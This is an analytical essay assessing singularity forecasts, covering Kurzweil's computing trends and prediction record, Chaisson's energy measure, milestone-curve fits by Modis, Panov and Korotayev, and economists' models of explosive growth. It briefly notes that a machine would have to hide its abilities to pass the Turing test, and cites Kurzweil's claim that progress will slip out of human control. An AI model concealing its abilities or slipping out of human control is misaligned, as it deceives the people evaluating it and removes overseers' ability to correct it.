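The most common objection to Kurzweil is that every exponential trend is the start of an S-curve. He accepts this for each individual technology. He plotted 49 calculators and computers, starting with the machines used in the 1890 US census, and found that electromechanical calculators gave way to relays, then vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the last of these five technologies. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001, regardless of which technology was in use.

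This is a good answer to the claim that growth must stop when transistors can shrink no further, but it does not show that a successor technology will always arrive, or arrive in time. Passenger transport also moved from horses to trains to aircraft, but *Halfway to the Singularity* points out that the fastest way to travel has hardly become faster since jet airliners appeared 70 years ago.

In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that Moore's law would end by 2019, and in 2005 he named three-dimensional molecular computing as the successor, with carbon nanotubes as the best candidate. AI chips are still made of silicon. Designers kept them improving exponentially by specialising them for the many simple calculations that AI needs, but this did not speed up the growth. The pace was uneven even over three years, with Epoch AI finding growth of only 6% a year until mid-2024 and then a rough doubling each year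 as buyers moved to Nvidia's new Blackwell chips.

In a 2024 New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor says that trends like Kurzweil's do not always continue as people expect. Kurzweil could reply that this one has lasted for more than a century. That record supports continued growth, but his dates require growth at a particular speed.

### The complexity brake

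In 2011 Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that the main obstacle was software, since a faster computer does not change the programs it runs. To write programs as intelligent as people, they thought, researchers would first need to understand human cognition, and that would get harder as they went along. In *The Complexity Brake*, Kling quotes their argument that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. Allen and Greaves called this effect the complexity brake. A computer contains billions of identical transistors, whereas evolution has shaped each structure in the brain for a particular job.

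In his 2005 book, Kurzweil calls hardware necessary but not sufficient, and says the software will come from reverse-engineering the brain, or working out its principles from its parts. In *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), he complains that Allen seems not to have read the book, which he had written to answer this kind of criticism. He argued there that the resolution of brain scans doubles every year and that researchers already had good models of a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. He concluded that they would understand all of the regions in detail within two decades. That deadline passed in 2025, and researchers still don't understand all of the regions in detail.

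Kurzweil has also argued that the brain must be simpler than it looks, because the human genome, once compressed, contains only about 50 million bytes. This limits how much design information people inherit, but a short description can still be hard to understand. The rules of chess fit on a single page, but reading them doesn't teach anyone how to beat a grandmaster. So far, Allen and Greaves have been closer to the truth about how hard the brain is to understand.

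But they were wrong about how much it mattered. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied within days that people can model and simulate systems they do not understand. He had brain scanning in mind. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lists three ways to get the software: understand the brain, duplicate it, or build something equivalent from scratch. Developers have come furthest with the third. They train large neural networks on text and other data, and the networks acquire abilities that nobody programmed and that researchers still cannot fully explain.

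Faster hardware makes some problems easy but leaves others hopeless without a better method, as an early program that Kurzweil describes in the sequel illustrates. The General Problem Solver of 1959 looked for proofs by combining basic axioms. With ten possible axioms at each of twenty steps, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences. A computer of the time performed about 100,000 operations per second and would have needed some 30 million years to go through them, even at one operation each. Kurzweil puts a Google cloud system of 2023 at 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, which would finish in four seconds. If the proof takes forty steps, however, there are 10⁴⁰ sequences, and the same system would need about 12 trillion years.

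Kurzweil contrasts the symbolic approach, in which programmers write rules, with the connectionist approach, in which a network of simple units learns from examples. The connectionist approach worked better. Correcting one mistake in a large set of rules tended to cause others, so symbolic systems reached what he calls a "complexity ceiling", which networks avoided once they had enough data and computing power. Allen and Greaves were right that hardware is not software, but cheap hardware let developers train software that they could not have written by hand. Kurzweil was right that more computing power would matter a great deal, but he expected it to be used mainly to study and imitate the brain.

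### Kurzweil's record

Kurzweil cites his past successes as a reason to trust his method. According to Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil's predictions*, he claims to have been right about 127 of 147 predictions, or 86%. He added that even the ones he marked as wrong were not all wrong.

Other people have scored Kurzweil's predictions much lower. For Stuart Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil*, nine volunteers judged 172 statements about 2009 from Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. They rated 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false, and could not decide about the rest. A second group rated 30% true and 57% false. *Halfway to the Singularity* reports a later assessment of 105 predictions for 2019, which found 24% accurate and 67% false.

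The difference comes partly from how one counts predictions. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong's volunteers scored these as two predictions, and one volunteer marked the first as false and the second, which required nothing to change, as true. Such easy successes raise a forecaster's score, and when a prediction is vague, a generous judge can mark it true where a strict one marks it false. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* also treats the scoring itself as a problem.

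The 42% score is hard to interpret because nobody has worked out what a well-informed rival would have scored. Armstrong regards it as far better than chance, since many of the predictions were specific, and calls Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment. That seems fair. Several reviewers noticed that things he predicted for 2009 had often come true by 2019, which suggests that he was better at predicting the direction of change than its speed. One reader who commented on Armstrong's results observed that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but done much better on software, including speech recognition and machine translation.

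### Was 2029 right?

Kurzweil first forecast human-level AI by 2029 in his 1999 book, and he has never changed the date. When he repeated the forecast at a conference of leading AI researchers in 2006, one attendee recalled "polite snickers". AI experts surveyed in 2018 still expected it around 2060. But by May 2022 the consensus on the forecasting website Metaculus had fallen to 2029, and it has at times since been as early as 2026. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop neural networks and had once dismissed Kurzweil's prediction, said in 2024 that it "no longer looks so silly".

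Kurzweil uses the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which. He has a bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under stricter rules than most versions use. In the sequel, he notes that a machine would have to hide some of its abilities to pass, because judges would recognize it as a machine if it solved any mathematical problem instantly. A machine can therefore match human ability before it passes the test.

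In 2024 the New York Times reported that the world was still waiting for a machine to discover its own mathematical theorem. By December 2026, AI systems had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and they could often complete software projects that take a skilled person a day or more. They still fail at much ordinary professional work, so they do not yet match people in every area. With three years left, Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 looks good, though some abilities arrived earlier than he predicted.

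His reasons for it have held up less well. Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain in about 2023, and scientists to have effective brain-based software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. Hardware improved more slowly, and neuroscience did not supply the software. Companies made up for the slower hardware by spending billions of dollars on it, and training on data made it unnecessary to understand the brain. The errors partly cancelled out, as they did for the 1960 population equation, when fast growth in one decade hid the slowdown in the next.

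A forecast date can be nearly right even if the reasoning behind it is partly wrong. Kurzweil's most general reason for his 2029 forecast was sound. Computing kept getting exponentially cheaper, and largely for that reason AI became possible decades earlier than most experts had expected. But the forecast's success supports only the parts of his argument that contributed to it.

### Merging with the machines

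The 2045 forecast relies much more on the other parts. It requires another vast increase in computing power and a way to connect that power to the brain. Kurzweil expects that in the 2030s people will link the upper layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain that handles abstract thought, to computers in the cloud. *Halfway to the Singularity* puts the requirement at a few million to a few tens of millions of channels between brain and machine.

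Reverse-engineering the brain would have helped with merging people and machines, since engineers who knew how each region worked would know better what to connect. Capable AI came instead from training on text, which does not provide the knowledge that merging still seems to need. Kurzweil now expects self-improving AI and nanotechnology to provide the missing science during the 2030s. They may, but then the 2045 date depends on how much AI can speed up laboratory research and medical trials, which price-performance charts cannot show.

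Merging is also Kurzweil's answer to the fear that machines will push people aside. He argues that if machines become part of us, they are no longer competitors and the resulting civilisation is still human. He is less reassuring about people who decline to merge. In the 2001 essay he writes that progress will "literally get out of our control", and that people who believe they can still pull the plug are under an illusion. He expects superhuman machines to look after biological people using only a trivial part of their powers. On his account, machines will overtake and displace people who do not merge, though he does not expect machines to replace them.

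Those who do merge may not fare differently. Kurzweil expects the artificial part of each mind to have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part in the 2030s, and millions of times by 2045. The biological part might then have little control over the whole mind, or it might still direct the artificial part, as a passenger who cannot drive tells a taxi driver where to go. Which of these happens depends on how the two parts are connected, and Kurzweil's equations describe only how much computing there will be.

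## Chaisson and the curves drawn through cosmic history

Kurzweil's price-performance formula covers little more than a century of computing. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson wanted a quantity that applies to stars, animals, societies and machines, so he could compare the present with the whole history of the universe. In his 2012 chapter, he describes Kurzweil's singularity as "a cultural tipping point" and tests the idea with energy data.

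### Energy per gram

Chaisson chose energy because scientists can measure it in almost anything. Information, which Kurzweil and many other AI forecasters prefer, seemed to him too abstract. Total energy would not work either, because a star has far more of it than an amoeba, although the amoeba is more complicated. He therefore uses energy rate density, the energy that flows through each gram of a system every second:

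energy rate density = power ÷ mass

He gives it in ergs per second per gram (erg/s/g). An erg is a ten-millionth of a joule, so 10,000 of these units equal one watt per kilogram. An adult who eats 2,700 kilocalories a day uses about 130 watts, or 1.3 × 10⁹ ergs per second. For a body of 70 kg, or 70,000 grams, the calculation is:

1.3 × 10⁹ ÷ 70,000 ≈ 2 × 10⁴ erg/s/g

The Sun is enormously powerful, but it is so heavy that only about 2 ergs pass through each gram of it per second. Gram for gram, a person uses about 10,000 times as much energy as the Sun.

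| System | Erg/s/g | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| The Sun | 2 | 0.0002 |
| Recently evolved plants | about 10⁴ | 1 |
| Human body | 2 × 10⁴ | 2 |
| Hunter-gatherers, 300,000 years ago | 3 × 10⁴ | 3 |
| Farmers, 10,000 years ago | 10⁵ | 10 |
| Human brain | 1.5 × 10⁵ | 15 |
| Laptop | 2.8 × 10⁵ | 28 |
| Industrial societies, nearly 200 years ago | 5 × 10⁵ | 50 |
| Most developed countries today | 2 × 10⁶ | 200 |
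| Boeing 747-400 | 2.7 × 10⁷ | 2,700 |
| F-35 fighter | 8.2 × 10⁷ | 8,200 |

The figures for societies include fuel as well as food.

### What Chaisson concludes

Chaisson finds that energy rate density is rising for both societies and machines, and faster for machines. Each may now be growing more slowly, but he says the two together grow faster than exponentially. He concludes that a technological singularity is near, by which he means an evolutionary milestone. He ranks it with the origin of life, the first stars and the birth of language, and sees no reason to think it will matter more than they did.

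He calls the growth of each series exponential because it forms a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic scales, but a straight line on such a graph indicates a power law. He also adds the two densities to get the combined curve, but their sum isn't the density of the combined system, just as adding the price per kilo of apples to that of pears doesn't give the price per kilo of a mixed bag.

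Taken alone, his figures for societies do show faster-than-exponential growth. Energy rate density took about 170,000 years to double between hunter-gatherers and farmers, about 4,000 years between farmers and industrial societies, and about 100 years since. But these doubling times rest on only four points, and the last is for the richest countries. The world average today is 5 × 10⁵, no higher than his figure for industrial societies two centuries ago.

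The slowdown is clearest in aircraft. The Wright brothers' engine of 1903 had an energy rate density of about 10⁶, and the Boeing 707 reached 2.3 × 10⁷ in 1959. The figure for the much later 747-400 is only about a sixth higher than the 707's.

Chaisson says his data are not accurate enough to show whether machines will supersede people. More accurate measurements of the energy flowing through machines would not settle the question either, because they would not show who controls the machines. People designed every machine in his table. In his account of how cars evolved, manufacturers try new features, customers choose among the results, and the manufacturers keep what works.

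Chaisson allows that people and machines might coexist, each becoming more like the other. He notes that earlier milestones often led to coexistence, as when plants and animals adapted to each other's benefit, but also that most complex systems in the history of the universe have disappeared. Even if people and machines did coexist, machines could displace people without replacing them.

Chaisson is much less cautious about whether people should halt the growth of machines. He answers that "we should not and could not", given the natural rise of his curves. This conclusion doesn't follow from data that he considers too poor for prediction. World population also rose along a steep curve for centuries, until parents chose to have fewer children.

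### Does energy measure complexity?

By Chaisson's measure, a 747 is 180 times as complex as a human brain. His value for the aircraft seems too high, since the engine power and mass he gives, 110 megawatts and 180 tons, yield only about a quarter of it. Even the lower value is far above the brain's.

In a comment printed after Chaisson's chapter, the physicist Theodore Modis calls energy rate density the best attempt he has seen to quantify complexity. But he says nobody will accept that riding a bicycle is ten times more complex than playing the violin. Chaisson's figures actually make cycling four times as complex, which is still hard to believe.

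Chaisson anticipates such doubts by noting that things that fly, whether insects, birds or aircraft, rank high in every category, and that flying is a complicated task. This defence is weak because a half-kilogram hair dryer that uses 1,500 watts has an energy rate density of 3 × 10⁷, higher than that of a 747, even though it contains little more than a heater and a fan.

Greater efficiency also lowers the measure. If engineers redesign a laptop to do the same work with half the power, its energy rate density falls by half. Chaisson suggests that the rising energy rate density of computers parallels Moore's law and may even explain it. His figures rise from 6.4 × 10⁴ for the ENIAC of the 1940s to 3.2 × 10⁵ for the Cray-1 supercomputer of the 1970s, but his figure for a laptop is slightly below the Cray's, even though computers improved enormously between the two.

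The comparison between societies and machines depends on which mass is counted. Chaisson divides a society's energy use by the mass of its people and leaves out their buildings and roads. World energy use is about 2,600 watts per person. If he added one tonne of buildings, roads and vehicles per person, the world average would fall to about 2.5 × 10⁴, close to the value for a human body.

Chaisson says that his measure indicates complexity, not necessarily intelligence. He explains that computers come close to brains on his scale largely because they process data so fast, and that this doesn't make them more intelligent. His chapter therefore gives good evidence that people use more and more energy and build machines that concentrate it, but little evidence about AI.

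### Turning dates into a curve

Other writers looked for acceleration in the timing of major events. *Countdown to Singularity*, a chart in Kurzweil's 2005 book, plots how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one. For example, the wheel and writing appeared about 4,900 years before 2000, and democracy followed about 2,500 years later. The Industrial Revolution and modern physics are only about 120 years apart. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the points fall roughly along a straight line.

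The chart stops about 30 years before the book appeared. Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005) extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about once a week. The problem is that the chart measures time back from the present. If the gaps between events shrink in proportion to the events' age, they reach zero at whatever date is taken as the present.

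Kurzweil based one version of the chart on data collected by Modis, who rejects his conclusion. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) explains that he combined 15 timelines containing 302 events and grouped the events into 28 milestones, from the big bang to the internet. He admits that only 12 of the timelines were independent. One consisted of his own guesses, and he had to supply the dates for another.

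He then calculated how much change each milestone brought:

change = importance ÷ time until the next milestone

Modis assumed that all the milestones were equally important, so the change each one brought depends only on the gap before the next, with a shorter gap meaning more change. The Industrial Revolution came 123 years before modern physics. The milestone that combines nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor came 45 years before the internet, so by this formula it brought 2.7 times as much change as the Industrial Revolution. But Modis did not measure the change separately, so his curve contains no information beyond the dates.

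The physicist Alexander Panov compiled a different list in Moscow. Panov (2005), in *Scaling law of the biological evolution*, names 19 "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life 4 billion years ago to the information revolution of 1950. The first phase lasted 2.5 billion years and the second 0.93 billion, and on average each phase is 2.67 times shorter than the one before. If tₙ is the date of revolution number n, then:

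tₙ = t* − T/2.67ⁿ

T is about 4 billion years, and t* is the date when the revolutions would become infinitely frequent. Panov's best estimate for t* was 2004, give or take 15 years.

Panov warned that there is no exact method for choosing the events and that his formula cannot seriously predict the far future. He used it mainly to look backwards, where it implies that the chemical evolution leading to life took five to seven billion years. But he cited evidence that this took less than 0.2 billion years on Earth, and suggested that the process began on older planets and that life later travelled here. A simpler explanation is that the pattern doesn't hold before his first event, in which case it may not hold after his last one.

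### One formula for two lists

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, re-analysed both lists. He divided one year by each gap to get y, the number of milestones per year. For the milestones Kurzweil took from Modis, the best fit is:

y = 2.054 / (2029 − t)^1.003

Here t is the calendar year. Because the exponent is almost exactly 1 and the numerator is close to 2, the next milestone always arrives after about half the time left until 2029. In 1829, with 200 years left, the next one was about 100 years away. This growth is hyperbolic, although Kurzweil describes the acceleration as exponential.

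Panov's list gives nearly the same formula, with 1.886 in the numerator, an exponent of 1.01 and a final date of 2027. Korotayev was astonished, because the lists are quite different. Modis used only Western sources, while most of Panov's were Russian, and they had no source in common. They also chose largely different events for the period between 400 million and 150,000 years ago. Korotayev says he began to take such calculations seriously only when he saw how closely the two formulas agreed.

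Part of the agreement comes from the method. If events happened 8,000, 4,000, 2,000 and 1,000 years ago, the gaps between them are 4,000, 2,000 and 1,000 years. Each gap is half the age of the earlier event, which automatically gives a power of 1. If each event is instead between a half and a tenth as old as the one before, the gaps are still between 50% and 90% of the earlier event's age, and this variation hardly shows on a graph that runs from billions of years to decades. The close fit therefore shows mainly that Modis and Panov both spread their events fairly evenly over a logarithmic scale.

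The final dates are less secure than the shape of the curve. Panov's own method gave 2004 for his list, while Korotayev's gave 2027. The 1960 population equation gives late 2026, close to Korotayev's date, but he attributes much of that match to coincidence. He does report one real link between population and the curve, citing Alexey Fomin's calculations that population grew between successive revolutions by about the same factor as the gaps between them shrank, roughly 2.5 to 2.8. If more people make more inventions, population growth could explain the human part of the curve, but not the billions of years before people existed.

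### Do old events drop off the lists?

The most serious objection to all these curves, which Modis raised himself, is that people know more about recent events than distant ones and list them in finer detail. When someone told him that he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the internet, he wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, and whether anyone would remember Facebook in a thousand years. Modis thought this bias toward recent events could be enough to explain the whole pattern, without any real acceleration.

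Modis (2025) later gave a partial answer in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that people are unlikely to forget the greatest events of the last 700,000 years. He adds that his forecasts depend mostly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period short enough for historians to know well. This reasonably defends the recent dates, but six milestones are very few to base a forecast on, and they are not evidence of a law that has held since the origin of life.

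Korotayev answers that independent lists agree. Their independence means that neither Modis nor Panov copied the other, but both worked in the early 2000s and could share a bias toward recent events without sharing sources.

A better test is to compare people who made such calculations at different times. If memory causes the crowding, each should find that the acceleration ends near their own day. Korotayev mentions earlier attempts by the historian Henry Adams, who in 1909 calculated a date of 1921, and by Sergey Grinchenko, who in 2001 calculated 1981. These dates and Panov's 2004 fit the suspicion of bias, but a second calculation by Adams gave 2025, more than a century after his own time.

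Some of the acceleration must be real, because it also appears in quantities that don't depend on anyone's choice of events. Population growth sped up over the centuries before 1960, and so did energy use per person. But these records cover only the human past, and they don't support the precise formula or its date.

### Speeding up or slowing down

Modis and Korotayev both use the curves to argue against a singularity. Modis fitted two curves to his 28 milestones. In one, change grows exponentially from each milestone to the next. In the other, it follows a bell-shaped curve, the growth rate of an S-curve. Both fitted the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

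| Next milestones | Exponential fit | Bell-shaped fit |
|---|---|---|
| 29th | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30th | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31st | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32nd | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33rd | 2021 | 2515 |

The exponential fit implied that milestones would be arriving every six days by 2022 and that change would become infinite less than a year later. Modis later pointed out in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that none of the first three predicted milestones had appeared. The bell-shaped fit did better, but in 2025 Modis counted AI as the next milestone and dated it to 2023, ten years earlier than that fit had forecast. He also inferred, solely from the curve's symmetry, that the universe will end in about 15 billion years.

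His 2025 study covers 14 milestones, from the control of fire to AI, and puts the next one around 2050 to 2052. He concludes that complexity has reached its peak. But the last four gaps between his major milestones are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. The most recent gap is the shortest, so by his own formula the change per milestone was still rising, and it falls only in the part of the curve that he extrapolated.

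Modis (2026) is more tentative in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*. He compares society to cream poured into coffee, which is easy to describe before and after the two liquids mix but complex while they swirl together. The comparison explains how complexity can fall, but not why society should behave like the coffee. Chaisson also distinguishes slower growth from decline, which Modis blurs. If each milestone adds less complexity than the last, complexity is still growing, but more slowly.

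Korotayev, too, reads the date in his formula as the start of a slowdown. His main reason is that world population followed the same kind of curve but departed from it in the early 1970s, decades before the curve's final date. He thinks the pace of milestones has already begun to slow in the same way. *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* also predicts that the trend will break down after its apparent final step, and suggests that energy supply could affect when this happens.

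The years since 1995, Modis's date for the internet, provide a rough check on Korotayev's formula. Starting from 1995, the formula predicts milestones in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026. Modis lists only AI, which suggests that the pace has indeed fallen behind the formula. But someone who counted smartphones, language models, AI agents and machine-made mathematics separately could find four. The test will soon become easier, because by the end of 2027 the formula predicts a milestone every six months, each supposedly comparable to the Industrial Revolution.

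The formula does not predict what happens after it fails. Modis expects society to restrain runaway trends without planning to. His example is deaths from car accidents in the United States, which stayed near 24 per 100,000 people a year for decades after the mid-1920s, even though the number of cars grew enormously. He suggests that the public demanded more safety whenever deaths rose well above that level. This kind of control works only if people notice the problem and have time to respond, which they might not if machines outpaced them.

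Modis also links the expected slowdown to population. On his curves, yearly population growth peaked in 1997, about 25 years before complexity did, and he notes that a newborn needs about that long to grow up and contribute. He does not claim this proves that population causes the slowdown. If it does, the forecast assumes that people will keep producing the new ideas, which may not hold once AI systems do much of the research.

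## Economists' tests for a singularity in growth data

Economic output can be measured without choosing milestones, and statistical agencies have published figures for it for decades. If machines are taking over human work, faster growth should eventually appear in those figures. In standard economic models, growth can speed up without limit once machines can replace labour in producing both goods and ideas.

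### Growth without a shortage of workers

A bakery can buy more ovens, but each extra oven adds less bread because a country cannot quickly produce more bakers. A machine that did the baker's work would remove this limit, since the bakery could use its profits to buy more of these machines as well as more ovens.

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, begin with a model that the economist Joseph Zeira published in 1998:

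growth of output per worker = g / (1 − α)

Here g is the growth rate of technology, and α reflects how much of the work machines do, which in this model equals the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. If technology improves by 1% a year and α is one third, output per worker grows by 1.5% a year. With α at 80% it grows by 5% a year, and with α at 95%, by 20%. Output per worker grows faster than technology because part of the extra output pays for more machines, which raise output again.

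If machines do everything, α is 1, the formula divides by zero, and growth never settles at a steady rate. Output grows double-exponentially as long as technology keeps improving at the rate g. In *Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek call growth a Type I explosion if it speeds up forever but output never reaches infinity, and a Type II explosion if output reaches infinity at a finite date, as in hyperbolic growth.

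Machines that also do research can produce a Type II explosion. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, give the condition, which in simplified notation is:

β + r > 1

β measures how much output rises when the economy has more machines, including machine workers, and r measures the returns to research. From the figures that Bloom and colleagues collected for the US economy, Erdil and Besiroglu take r to be about 0.32, so doubling research effort raises productivity by about 25%. If β is 0.68, doubling the machines raises output by 60%. The two effects together exactly double output (1.25 × 1.6 = 2), which is just enough to keep growth steady. With any higher β, growth accelerates towards infinity. Economists often set β at 1, because a second copy of every factory and worker should produce as much as the first.

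So ideas can get harder to find and growth can still explode. The calculation assumes, however, that machines can replace people in every task.

### The task that machines cannot do

Zeira's formula implies that growth should have sped up as automation spread. But in the United States, growth and capital's share of income stayed fairly stable for most of the twentieth century as machines took over a great deal of work. One possible reason is that people invented new tasks as fast as machines took over old ones. Aghion and colleagues base another explanation on the economist William Baumol's "cost disease", arguing that growth depends less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve.

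Suppose ten people run a bakery, and each does one of ten equally long tasks. Machines then take over nine of the tasks and do them instantly and for free. All ten people move to the last task, and the bakery makes ten times as much bread. After that, faster machines can't increase output any further. The whole price of a loaf now pays for the one task that people still do, and the automated tasks account for none of it. Similarly, farming has become a tiny part of rich economies because machines made food cheap.

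The bakery is an extreme case because no amount of one task can make up for a shortage of another. Erdil and Besiroglu allow for some flexibility. If machines do everything except a fraction f of the tasks, and do it in unlimited quantities, output rises by a factor of:

f^((1 − ρ)/ρ)

The number ρ is negative, and the further it is below zero, the more a shortage of one task holds back the rest. When only a tenth of the tasks are left to people, output rises 100-fold if ρ is −1, about 32-fold if it is −2, and only tenfold in the bakery, where ρ is minus infinity.

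Erdil and Besiroglu consider −1 plausible. But they take their range from studies of how easily firms swap labour for capital, and it may be harder to swap one task for another. The assumption of unlimited machine work is also generous, since they estimated in 2023 that all the computing hardware in the world could run at most 100 million human-equivalent workers, fewer than the US labour force. A hundredfold increase means growth of 58% a year if it takes a decade, but less than 10% a year if it takes half a century.

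In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, so automation becomes nearly complete. Growth stays steady, and workers still receive about two-thirds of all income, because the few tasks they do are essential and expensive.

Economists still disagree about whether this limit would hold. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), tasks that improve slowly hold growth back in recent models by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, even when AI produces ideas as well as goods, while a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues allows a singularity despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) similarly reaches infinite output in finite time, because production in its model generates data that let machines take over further tasks, removing each bottleneck before it can stop growth. Equations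 cannot settle the underlying dispute about whether some essential task will resist automation for a long time.

### Nordhaus's six tests

William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate at Yale, looked for signs that should appear in the statistics before growth takes off. In the model he uses in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), computers and other information capital gradually replace workers. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* describes a typical simulation, in which the number of workers stays constant, capital improves by 10% a year, and the elasticity of substitution is 1.25.

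That elasticity means that when machines become half as expensive relative to workers, firms use about 2.4 times as many machines per worker, so they spend 19% more on machines relative to wages. Capital's share of income slowly rises, and growth accelerates even though the pace of innovation never changes. If the elasticity were below 1, the share of spending that goes to machines would shrink as they became cheaper, and growth would not accelerate.

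The table follows the summary in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

| Expected before a singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It was slowing | Failed |
| Capital's share of income approaches 100% | It was rising by about half a point a year | Passed, but about a century away |
| Capital becomes much cheaper | Outside computing, prices fell slowly | Failed |
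| Capital grows relative to output | It was slowly shrinking | Failed |
| Information capital dominates the capital stock | Its share was rising | Passed, but over a century away |
| Wage growth speeds up | It was slowing | Failed |

Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near, and the two tests that passed imply a date after 2100. That date assumes that slow trends continue at their present pace, but people who expect a singularity expect those trends to accelerate. The tests are strong evidence against the idea that computers were already transforming the economy when he wrote, but much weaker evidence against a sudden change later.

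Some of the tests also depend on his model, in which wages rise because workers remain useful while machines become plentiful. If machines could do every job as cheaply as people, wages might fall instead, so slow wage growth is ambiguous evidence. Productivity is the most informative test, because almost every version of the hypothesis requires it to accelerate.

More recent figures do not show that acceleration. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics revisited*, US growth between 2002 and 2024 exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, during the housing bubble, and in 2021, after the pandemic recession. In September 2026, Moll and Imas's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* still put current growth at about 2%. Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41* lists a July 2026 New York Times headline stating that American workers are more productive than ever and that AI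 is not the key. Record productivity is weak evidence of acceleration, since productivity sets a record in most years even when it grows slowly.

Information capital has changed more. Spending on AI chips rose fivefold between 2023 and 2025, from roughly 0.04% of world output to a little under 0.2%. This strengthens the result of a test that Nordhaus's data had already passed, but the purchases show only that companies expect the chips to be profitable.

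### Explosive growth, for and against

Davidson's 2021 study defined explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30% a year, which would double the economy in under three years. Erdil and Besiroglu use the same threshold, but measure growth from the previous peak so that recovery from a disaster does not count. They report that Davidson gave explosive growth a 30% chance this century if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. They themselves put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about 50%.

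One of their arguments needs no new ideas at all, only enough machine workers. They calculate that output can grow by more than 30% a year if a machine that does one person's work costs less than:

$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of income that the economy saves and invests. An economy that saves 20% could pay up to $15,000, which happens to be their 2023 estimate of what enough computing to match a human brain would cost. But that estimate is very uncertain. If the brain does ten times as much computing as they assume, the cost is $150,000, and people would have to save their entire income. At the rate at which they expected hardware prices to fall, it would take about eight years to make up that difference. The figure also leaves out robots, without which a machine worker cannot lay bricks.

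They also think governments are unlikely to prevent the change. Their precedent is England, which banned skilled workers from emigrating and firms from exporting machinery. From the 1780s smugglers often got both abroad, and in the 1840s the government gave up. The case shows how hard it is to keep a profitable technology from rivals. It is weaker evidence about whether a country could limit its own use of a technology, because England never tried to stop its own factories from using the machines.

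In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Besiroglu argues that such an acceleration would have precedents, since growth sped up after both the invention of farming and the Industrial Revolution. He adds that poorer countries have often grown by more than 10% a year while catching up with richer ones. But those countries could copy existing techniques, while the leading economies have nobody to copy. Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* describes both studies as useful thought experiments with limited methods.

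Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, contrast the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2% to US output over ten years, with forecasters who think the world economy could grow by more than 30% a year. They offer a detailed model called GATE to bridge the gap between these views. Its default scenario, according to *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027. US growth is near 2% a few months before 2027, so the scenario's timing looks badly wrong.

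Moll and Imas accept that AI's abilities are exploding but doubt that economic output will do the same. They suggest asking how rich people will be in 15 years instead of guessing a growth rate. Doubling the economy in 15 years requires growth of 4.7% a year, and a tenfold increase requires 16.6%. They consider annual growth of 4–5% a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years and growth above 10% extremely unlikely.

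They argue that double-digit growth requires five conditions at once. Automation must spread quickly through the whole economy, and people must keep spending heavily on what machines produce. Firms must be willing to invest, with customers able to buy the output. Cyberattacks must not destroy much of the gain, and AI must take over research. This is a good reason for caution, but these conditions are not independent. If AI could do nearly all research, it would probably also help to automate the rest of the economy and defend computer networks, so multiplying five separate probabilities gives too low an answer.

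Moll has backed his view with a bet, described in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). He and an ally staked $240,000 against $60,000 from three opponents, including the philosopher William MacAskill. Moll's side wins unless US output per person, after inflation, rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a single year by the end of 2033. At those odds, the bet favours MacAskill's side if the chance of such growth is above 20%, so they could take the bet without thinking it likely. The bet is still more useful than most forecasts, because both sides agreed in advance on what would prove them wrong.

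### How much computing people want

The point that people must keep spending on what machines produce is an old one. The Australian economist John Quiggin sketched the relevant analysis in *Singularity draft review* (2005), a review of Kurzweil's book. He recognised its relevance two decades later, when he read a discussion of the essay by Moll and Imas, and reprinted it in *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026).

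His argument depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, which measures how much more of it people buy when it gets cheaper. Suppose the price halves. If people buy three times as much, they spend 50% more on computing, and its share of the economy grows. If they buy only one and a half times as much, they spend 25% less, and the share shrinks.

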